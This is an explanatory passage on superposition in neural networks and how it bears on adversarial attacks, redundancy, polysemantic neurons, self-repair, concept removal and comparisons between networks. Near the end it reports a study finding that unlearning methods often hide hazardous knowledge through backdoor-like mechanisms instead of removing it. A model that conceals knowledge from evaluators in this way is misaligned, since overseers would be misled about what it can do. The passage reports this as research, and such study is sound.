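The number of features per dimension doesn't fully explain how vulnerable a model is, though. When Gorton and Lewis used a more standard attack, which follows the gradient of the error, vulnerability dipped when the features formed antipodal pairs. Models trained on adversarial inputs were also often more robust than expected from their number of features per dimension. Gorton and Lewis suspect that some arrangements of overlapping features are easier to attack than others.

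Gorton and Lewis's evidence from a real network, the image classifier ResNet18, is indirect because they could not change its superposition. They fitted sparse autoencoders to versions of the network with different amounts of adversarial training. For the same number of active latents, the autoencoders reconstructed the activations of the more robust versions more accurately. They took this as a sign of less superposition, since fewer overlapping features should be easier to reconstruct. But adversarial training might also make activations easier to reconstruct in other ways, for example by making them vary along fewer directions.

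They also found that a strong attack raised the average number of active latents in the network's last stage from 126 to 351. This increase would be expected if attacks work by activating many features slightly. It could also happen because the autoencoder wasn't trained on such unusual activations and needed more latents to represent them.

### Attacks that follow the overlaps

Stevinson and colleagues tested the mechanism more directly. Their small networks receive evidence for each of several classes, pass it through a narrow linear layer, and must output the class with the most evidence. The researchers can work out the right answer after any change to the input, so they don't count an attack as successful if it changes the right answer.

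In such a network, the best attack from class A to class B changes each input in proportion to how far that input's direction points towards B and away from A. The attack can therefore change the evidence for unrelated classes. Suppose A and B have perpendicular directions in a plane. If a third class points halfway between them, the attack doesn't change the evidence for it. If it instead points halfway between A and the opposite of B, the attack changes the evidence for it more than the evidence for A or B. Both arrangements have three classes in two dimensions, so the number of classes per dimension doesn't determine the attack.

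The attacks that the researchers found by following the gradient closely matched this prediction. The cosine similarity was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions, compared with zero for random changes.

When the layer was as wide as the number of classes, the network gave each class its own perpendicular direction, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. The attacks failed because, in this task, the score for a class depends only on the evidence for that class when the directions don't overlap, so changing the network's answer means changing the right answer too.

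The next table gives the percentage of inputs that networks of two widths classified correctly under attack.

| Classes per dimension | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer with 2 dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| Layer with 5 dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

These figures also count ordinary mistakes, which may be why the networks with one class per dimension score below 100%. Each step to the right adds classes, which could make the task harder even without superposition. But the number of classes can't be the whole explanation, because the network with 8 classes in 2 dimensions scored 11.1%, while the one with 10 classes in 5 dimensions scored 87.2%.

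Overlaps can also explain why an attack designed for one network often fools another. Stevinson and colleagues trained networks from different random starting points and tested attacks on 45 pairs of networks. When the inputs were independent, many arrangements of directions worked equally well, so each network learned a different one and only 5% of attacks transferred. Making inputs occur in pairs raised the transfer rate to 33%. When a single pattern governed which inputs occurred together, the networks learned nearly the same arrangement, and 98% of attacks transferred.

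The results for real image classifiers are more mixed. The researchers trained vision transformers to sort pictures into ten classes and varied the width of a layer just before the output. They measured accuracy on clean pictures, pictures with common corruptions such as blur, and adversarial pictures. The last column shows how closely an attack's effects on the other eight classes matched the overlaps between class directions.

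| Width | Clean | Corrupted | Adversarial | Correlation with overlaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57.6% | 50.2% | 11.5% | 0.89 |
| 3 | 78.2% | 66.5% | 12.9% | 0.81 |
| 5 | 87.5% | 74.8% | 13.4% | 0.59 |
| 10 | 89.1% | 77.2% | 13.8% | 0.16 |

In the narrow layers, the overlaps strongly influenced the effect of an attack. But widening the layer to give each class its own dimension hardly improved adversarial accuracy, so the attacks evidently exploited other weaknesses, possibly including superposition in earlier layers. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is enough to cause adversarial vulnerability but is not required for it.

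### Does adversarial training always reduce superposition?

*Superposition as Lossy Compression* tested whether adversarial training reduces superposition and found that the training could either raise or lower F, the paper's estimate of the effective number of features. If superposition were the main cause of adversarial vulnerability, one might expect adversarial training to reduce superposition everywhere.

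Adversarial training raised F to as much as double its original value when networks had only two classes of picture to tell apart, but lowered it by up to 60% when there were ten. Networks with one hidden layer of 8 neurons lost effective features regardless of the number of classes, while those with 512 neurons gained them even with ten classes. In a ResNet-18 trained on ten classes, F fell by up to half in the early layers and rose up to fourfold in the deepest ones. The rise disappeared when the network was a quarter as wide.

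The paper calls these two regimes abundance and scarcity. A network with plenty of room for its task can add features that help it resist attacks, while one with little room has to drop features. This account doesn't fit every result, because in some cases mild adversarial training raised F and stronger training lowered it below its starting value, which the paper doesn't explain.

The studies differ in what they changed and in how they measured superposition.

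| Study | What changed | Measure of superposition | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elhage and colleagues | Sparsity in toy models | Features per dimension, from the weights | Vulnerability rose with superposition |
| Gorton and Lewis, toy models | Sparsity and adversarial training | Features per dimension, from the weights | Adversarial training lowered superposition |
| Gorton and Lewis, ResNet18 | Adversarial training | Autoencoder reconstruction error | Error fell |
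| Stevinson and colleagues, small networks | Width and number of classes | Classes per dimension | Vulnerability rose with superposition |
| *Superposition as Lossy Compression* | Adversarial training, task and network size | F, from autoencoder activations | F rose or fell |

These results conflict less than they seem to. The toy models of Gorton and Lewis have 100 features and only 20 dimensions, so we could expect them to show only scarcity. Their ResNet18 had to distinguish a thousand classes, while the one whose deep layers gained features had to distinguish only ten. The scarcity account would predict roughly this difference in results, although the studies also used different measures.

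F can also rise without more overlap. If F doubled from 50 to 100 in a layer of 512 neurons, every effective feature could still have its own dimension.

The results contradict the claim that adversarial training always leaves a network with fewer features. They are still compatible with the claim that overlapping features can make a network vulnerable to attack, because a network can gain features without making them overlap more.

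When adversarial training reduces superposition, it may do so as a side effect of making the network drop features that are easy to corrupt. Dropping them would make the network more robust, and having fewer features to store would reduce superposition. The toy models in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* had 30 strong features and 70 weak ones, with the strong ones scaled up to 30 times the size of the weak ones. Adversarial training made the models drop exactly the 70 weak features at all four sparsity levels tested. Ordinary training dropped none at two of those levels.

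The weak features were unlikely to withstand the attack in this experiment. The attack's size depended on the whole input, which the strong features dominated, so the attacker's budget was about five to seven times the largest value a weak feature could take. The result shows that the proposed order of events is possible, but a real network's features may not divide so neatly into strong and weak.

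A more decisive experiment would reduce the overlaps in a network of fixed width, without removing features or lowering its accuracy, and then attack the network. Shi and colleagues list this as an unresolved problem. Stevinson and colleagues may have come closest so far, by forcing a single class direction to stay perpendicular to all the others. Attacks between the remaining classes then left that class's inputs unchanged. This confirms that attacks use overlaps, but it doesn't show that removing overlaps would make a real network safe.

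### Do extra copies stop an attack?

Redundancy can protect a network against many kinds of damage without protecting it against adversarial inputs. Suppose we duplicate every hidden neuron in any network and halve all the weights leading out of the hidden neurons. The new network gives the same output for every input, so the same adversarial inputs fool it. But losing a neuron does less damage, because its duplicate still supplies half of the original signal.

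Copying a value protects it only from faults that occur after the copies are made. If an attacker changes the input, three neurons that hold copies of one value all hold the same wrong value, so a majority vote between them can't correct it. An error-correcting code has the same limitation, since an altered input can produce a valid codeword for the wrong message. Activation plateaus may absorb small disturbances inside a network, but an attack that has grown large enough in earlier layers will push the activations past the plateau's edge.

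Copies can help against an attack if they respond to it differently, for instance because they are separately trained networks. Combining the three disk drives in the earlier example cut the error rate from 10% to 3%, but only because the drives made their errors independently. If three networks always fail on the same inputs, a vote between them doesn't reduce the error rate.

The transfer rates that Stevinson and colleagues measured indicate roughly how much this matters. Suppose an attack fools one of three networks, and each of the other two has the measured chance of being fooled. The right answer loses its majority if the attack also fools at least one of them.

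| Pattern in the training inputs | Attacks that transfer | Chance that the right answer loses its majority |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 5% | 10% |
| In pairs | 33% | 55% |
| One shared pattern | 98% | over 99.9% |

The calculation assumes that the other two networks are independent of each other and that the attacker designed the attack for only one of the three. An attacker with access to all three could look for an input that fools them together, so even the first row may be optimistic. Training the networks from different random starting points gave useful protection only when the data allowed them to learn different arrangements.

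Early work on ensembles, groups of networks that decide together, was more hopeful. *Ensemble Methods as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks* (2017) reported that ensembles whose members differed in their random starting points or training samples were considerably more robust to certain attacks, but it tested only simple ones. *Deep Neural Network Ensembles against Deception* (2019) argued that an adversarial input is unlikely to push different networks towards the same wrong answer. This is a reason to make an ensemble's members as different as possible rather than just adding more.

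Redundancy within a single network tends to accompany adversarial robustness. *On the Properties of Adversarially-Trained CNNs* (2022) counted near-duplicate feature maps, the grids of activations that an image network's filters produce. Among adversarially trained networks, the more robust ones had more duplicates. Nanda and colleagues found that they could discard far more neurons from an adversarially trained classifier than from an ordinary one and still nearly match the full layer's accuracy.

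These correlations don't show that the duplicates stop attacks. Adversarial training could produce both the duplicates and the robustness, for example by making a network drop fragile features and use the freed neurons to repeat the ones that remain. The robustness would then come from the features the network kept rather than from the number of copies. Ordinary training can also produce duplicates, since wide networks had more of them than narrow ones even without adversarial training.

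## Judging claims about interpretability

Interpretability researchers study what the parts of a trained network do. They look at what makes a neuron respond, remove parts to see what changes, and compare one network's activations with another's. Compression and redundancy can both affect the results, but so can other factors. People often settle on one explanation before ruling out the others.

### Neurons that respond to unrelated things

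One neuron in the image classifier ResNet50 responds to lipstick and wild boars. Another responds to clock faces, combination locks and tall birds that walk on the ground. Researchers have often taken such neurons as a sign that a layer has more features than neurons and so represents them in superposition.

*Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) takes these examples from an earlier study and attributes them to feature directions that don't line up with the neurons, as in the earlier example of two perpendicular features rotated by 45 degrees.

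This explanation fits some parts of a network better than others. An MLP layer applies a nonlinearity to each neuron separately, which somewhat encourages features to line up with neurons. A transformer's residual stream, the running total of the layers' outputs, has no such operation, so there is little to make features line up with its coordinates. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) illustrates a case like this, with only as many features as neurons but several features mixed in every neuron.

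Features can also share a neuron by accident. Lecomte et al., in *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, show that a network's random starting weights can assign two features to the same neuron, and that training can then strengthen the overlap even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own. Suppose each of 100 features settles on one of 1,000 neurons at random. The features form 4,950 pairs, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of sharing a neuron, so about five pairs will share one even though at least 900 neurons are free.

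A neuron in a language model may seem to combine two concepts because it detects a word with two meanings. For example, a neuron that responds to "bank" in texts about both rivers and loans may only be detecting the word. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) argues that this confounds the usual measures of superposition, because earlier studies didn't check whether the inputs that activate a neuron share a word.

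| Explanation | Observation that would support it |
|---|---|
| Superposition | A decoder can read back more features than the layer has dimensions |
| Rotated coordinates | The feature directions are perpendicular, and rotating them back gives each feature its own coordinate |
| Chance sharing | Some features still share neurons in a layer much wider than the number of features, and less often the wider it gets |
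| A word with two meanings | The neuron stops responding when a synonym replaces the word |

The first two tests need good estimates of the feature directions, which are hard to get in a large network. The third needs several networks of different widths, each trained long enough for the features to separate. In Bal's toy models, rare features shared dimensions early in training and separated later, so a network that hasn't finished training can seem to have too few dimensions when it has enough.

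### Are individual neurons readable after all?

In October 2026, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argued that researchers had misread the best-known evidence for superposition. The most famous polysemantic neuron, in the image model InceptionV1, responded to cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata, who had helped make the case for such neurons, now thinks this one detects pointed shapes. If so, it should respond to other pointed things. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that it responds to pool tables but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

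Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with later improvements to the architecture, keeping its size and training data the same. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99–100% were in the new version. The new version had no more neurons than the original, so a shortage of neurons can't explain why the original's were hard to interpret.

The retrained models covered a 300-fold range of sizes. In a small model, a single neuron might respond to many kinds of car, while a larger model had separate neurons for specific kinds. Using one neuron for all cars is still compression, but it loses the distinction between kinds of car unless other neurons record it, whereas superposition keeps two features distinct with some interference between them.

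Counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Many of the remaining oddities seem to come from neurons whose role grew during training. For example, one neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

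The percentage of neurons judged interpretable depends on what counts as one job and on whether weak activations count. In 2023 Cammarata had interpreted only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, but now finds one main meaning for about 70% of a random sample of 500. The model hasn't changed, so the low figure must have depended a lot on the tools and the standard used. The blogger thezvi points out in *I Can See Everything* that going from 1.7% to 90% isn't a like-for-like comparison.

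Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, followed up by testing Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each run raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. Most neurons had one role, or one that mattered far more than the rest, though some were genuinely polysemantic. A second model, given only a written description of a neuron, could predict with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would respond to a passage. However, the test used random text for comparison, which made it easier than telling apart passages on similar subjects.

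The inputs a neuron responds to can also seem less related than its effects on the output. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that responds both to the password-cracking program John the Ripper and to the author of the Gospel of John. In both cases, it makes the model more likely to write "John". In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This figure wouldn't include a neuron that adds one concept when its activation is positive and another when it is negative.

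Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks Cammarata defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. (The random-subset experiments described earlier were by a different Nanda.) Neel Nanda also worries that a partial explanation of a neuron could miss a different meaning it has in combination with others. Neither the percentages nor the 1% figure rules this out.

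Even if every neuron had one meaning, the network could still use superposition in its residual stream. Each MLP neuron adds a multiple of one fixed vector to this stream. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 MLP neurons and a residual stream of 1,600 dimensions, or 192 neurons per dimension, so their vectors can't all be orthogonal. This doesn't prove superposition, since many neurons may write the same feature, but neurons with one meaning each aren't evidence against superposition there. The post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* also treats superposition and polysemantic neurons as separate matters.

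Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not among the MLP neurons, because the residual stream needs compression much more and superposition everywhere would create too much interference. Networks could remove the interference with error correction, as in the design by Hänni and colleagues, but Linsefors doubts that this would be worthwhile. Splitting a model's weights into separate components also revealed fewer active components than neurons in the MLP layers.

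I would put more weight on this division than on the claim that superposition was a mistake.

 The low activity that Tigges and colleagues measured is also the condition under which overlapping directions cause little interference.

### Components that seem not to matter

As the parity example showed, a network may still use a part whose removal changes nothing. *Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability* (2020) cites several studies in which networks could still recognise a concept after researchers removed the neurons most selective for it. Other parts of the network may have compensated for the loss.

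McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) looked for this in *The Hydra Effect*, using a language model with 7 billion parameters and prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". They measured how much each layer directly raised the score of the model's preferred next word. Then they replaced one attention layer's output with its output on a different prompt and measured all the layers again.

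In the examples, a later attention layer partly compensated for the removed part by increasing its contribution, while most other attention layers hardly changed. The developers had trained the model without dropout, so the compensation wasn't learned from training with missing parts.

Later MLP layers also compensated, but differently. They normally lower the preferred word's score, and they lowered it less when the attention layer contributed less. This reduces the damage without any spare copy of what the attention layer did.

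Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured self-repair for single attention heads, the units that make up an attention layer. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the score of the correct next word, but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. They found self-repair in several families of models, including in Pythia-1B across a million tokens of ordinary training text. It was rarely complete and varied enormously from token to token for the same head, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

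Possibly 30% of the self-repair came from normalisation, a step that rescales the residual stream to a standard size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so normalisation scales up what remains. If the correct word has a score of 15 and the missing head contributed 0.5, the score falls to 14.5. Scaling up by 2% brings it back to 14.79, a loss of only 0.21. A researcher could easily mistake this recovery for the work of a backup head, though no other component has changed what it does.

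Rushing and Nanda also discuss a more speculative explanation, in which each layer improves the current prediction of the next word. Later layers would then correct some of the damage through their normal computation.

A component can also have a large effect on only a few tokens. If a head adds 0.5 to the correct word's score on 2% of tokens and nothing on the rest, its average contribution is 0.01. Rushing and Nanda therefore focused on the 2% of tokens where each head had the largest direct effect.

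| Why removal seems harmless | How to check |
|---|---|
| The component does nothing | Its direct effect is near zero on every kind of input, and removing it together with others adds no damage |
| Another component takes over | The other component's contribution grows, and removing both does much more harm |
| Later layers push back less | Holding those layers at their original outputs brings the damage back |
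| Normalisation scales up the rest | Holding the scaling factor fixed brings the damage back |
| The component is rarely needed | Removal does harm on the inputs where its direct effect is largest |

Testing parts one at a time can miss such backups, and would have missed them among Shilov and colleagues' six neurons for words after "an". Shone and Dunlap found in 2026 that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. Most of those neurons represented concepts related to the fact, so they may contribute different pieces of evidence rather than hold copies of the answer.

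### Concepts that are hard to remove

Superposition means that different concepts share dimensions, which would explain why deleting one concept harms another. Representing one concept in several circuits is a form of redundancy. People sometimes confuse the two when they use superposition to explain why a concept survives attempts to delete it, arguing that the network has several circuits for the concept and relies on another when one is removed.

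The model h = Wf shows the difference. Suppose a researcher knows a concept's exact direction and removes the activation's component along it. The activation is then the same whether or not the concept was present, however much its direction overlapped with others. A second concept whose direction has an overlap of 0.3 with the first loses some signal, so a readout along its own direction gives 0.91 instead of 1. If the network also represents the first concept along another direction, a decoder can still find it there.

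| How the layer represents the concept | Can a new probe still find it? | Does removal weaken other concepts? |
|---|---|---|
| One direction, perpendicular to the others | no | no |
| One direction, overlapping with others | no | yes |
| Two perpendicular copies, separate from the others | yes | no |
| Two copies, overlapping with others | yes | yes |

The table assumes that the researcher removes one exact direction and that the remaining concepts give no clue to the missing one, though in practice they often give one. For example, a text's vocabulary reveals its language, so a new probe might identify the language even if the layer had no second copy of it. To distinguish a second copy from this kind of inference, a researcher can check which other concepts the new probe relies on, then see whether a probe still succeeds after removing those too.

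Superposition can make a concept hard to remove by making its direction hard to estimate. If the estimated direction has a cosine similarity of 0.9 with the true one, removing the estimated direction leaves about 44% of the concept's signal in place. A better estimate would fix this, but it wouldn't help remove a second copy of the concept.

A concept may also persist because nobody really removed it. Unlearning methods retrain a model to make it forget something, such as hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that most of the methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge instead, through mechanisms similar to a backdoor. A lower test score doesn't show whether a method removed the knowledge or hid it, and knowledge that reappears later may have been hidden all along rather than recovered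 from a backup copy.

### More latents than dimensions

The researcher chooses how many latents a sparse autoencoder has, and even the effective feature count is too high if several latents represent the same feature.

Feature splitting can happen in a layer with no superposition. Suppose a layer has two dimensions and two features in perpendicular directions. Each feature is present at strength 1 on half of all inputs, independently of the other. An autoencoder could have two latents, one for each feature, or three, for the first feature alone, the second alone, and both together.

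| Latents | Average number active | Average total activation | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| One for each feature | 1.00 | 1.00 | exact |
| First alone, second alone, both | 0.75 | 0.85 | exact |

The autoencoder with three latents is sparser and just as accurate, so training that rewards sparsity would favor it. It has 1.5 latents per dimension, although the layer has only one feature per dimension. If each feature were present on only 1% of inputs, the extra latent would reduce total activation by just 0.3%.

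The two features in this example are uncorrelated. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) shows more generally that splitting and hedging depend on how often features occur together, not on whether they are correlated. In hedging, one latent mixes several features. Earlier work had linked splitting to autoencoders with very many latents, but the paper shows that both splitting and hedging can happen in narrow ones too. A smaller dictionary can therefore still split features, and hedging can make the count too low.

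Shi and colleagues review an experiment by Korznikov and colleagues (2026) on autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting points. These autoencoders scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations, such as how well a written description predicts when a latent is active and how editing along its direction changes the model's output. If nearly random directions do almost as well, a high score is weak evidence that the trained directions are the network's own features.

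Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on a scale that runs from finding a feature in the activations to explaining the network's computation. A successful probe supports only a claim near the bottom of the scale. To support a claim near the top, researchers have to change the feature and measure how the network's behaviour changes. Researchers who want to count features should also check that the same directions reappear when the autoencoder starts from different random weights or has a larger dictionary, and that these directions do clearly better than random directions.

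### Comparing two networks

Researchers often compare networks by giving them the same inputs and measuring how similar their activations are. Representational similarity analysis checks whether inputs that produce similar activations in one network also do so in the other. Centered kernel alignment does much the same with a different formula, and a third method fits a linear map to predict one network's activations from the other's. Researchers also use these methods to compare networks with brains.

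Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026) proved in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* that two networks can get a low similarity score even when they represent the same features, because they may arrange those features differently. Suppose the directions for "dog" and "trombone" overlap in one network, while "dog" and "grass" overlap in the other. A picture of a dog then resembles a picture of a trombone in the first network but not in the second, although both networks represent all three features.

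Rotating a whole layer doesn't change the scores from the first two methods, because it leaves every overlap unchanged. The scores can drop, however, when the networks differ in which features overlap. For uncorrelated features with equal variance, Liu and colleagues showed that both scores depend only on how closely the two networks' overlaps match. If the networks represent the same n features in m dimensions, but each assigns them independent random directions, the expected score is about m/(m + n). For the earlier layer with 100,000 features in 4,096 dimensions, that is about 0.04, even though the two networks represent the same features.

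Networks that share fewer features can score higher than networks with identical features. The table shows the same calculation for pairs of layers with 10,000 features each.

| Dimensions in each layer | Features in common | Expected similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | all | 0.09 |
| 5,000 | all | 0.33 |
| 5,000 | half | 0.17 |

The last pair shares only half its features but scores nearly twice as high as the first, because its layers are less compressed. Liu and colleagues found the same kind of reversal in simulations. Real networks may do better than the table suggests, since networks with similar training can end up with similar overlaps.

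Liu and colleagues tested whether two networks have the same features by recovering each network's features and comparing them. They trained pairs of autoencoders, starting from different random weights, to compress the same sparse features into a narrow layer. As the layer got narrower, the raw activations became less similar, but the similarity score for the recovered features stayed near 1 until the layer was too narrow for accurate recovery. Below that width, a low score can reflect a real difference if one network can no longer separate features that the other can.

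Sparse autoencoders that had never seen the true features restored only part of the similarity. In existing vision and language models, the autoencoders' latents were also more similar than the raw activations, as expected if the models used superposition. But an autoencoder leaves out whatever it can't reconstruct, and if two models differ mainly in what their autoencoders leave out, their latents will look more alike for that reason. Comparing what each autoencoder failed to reconstruct would help show how much of the increase comes from this omission.
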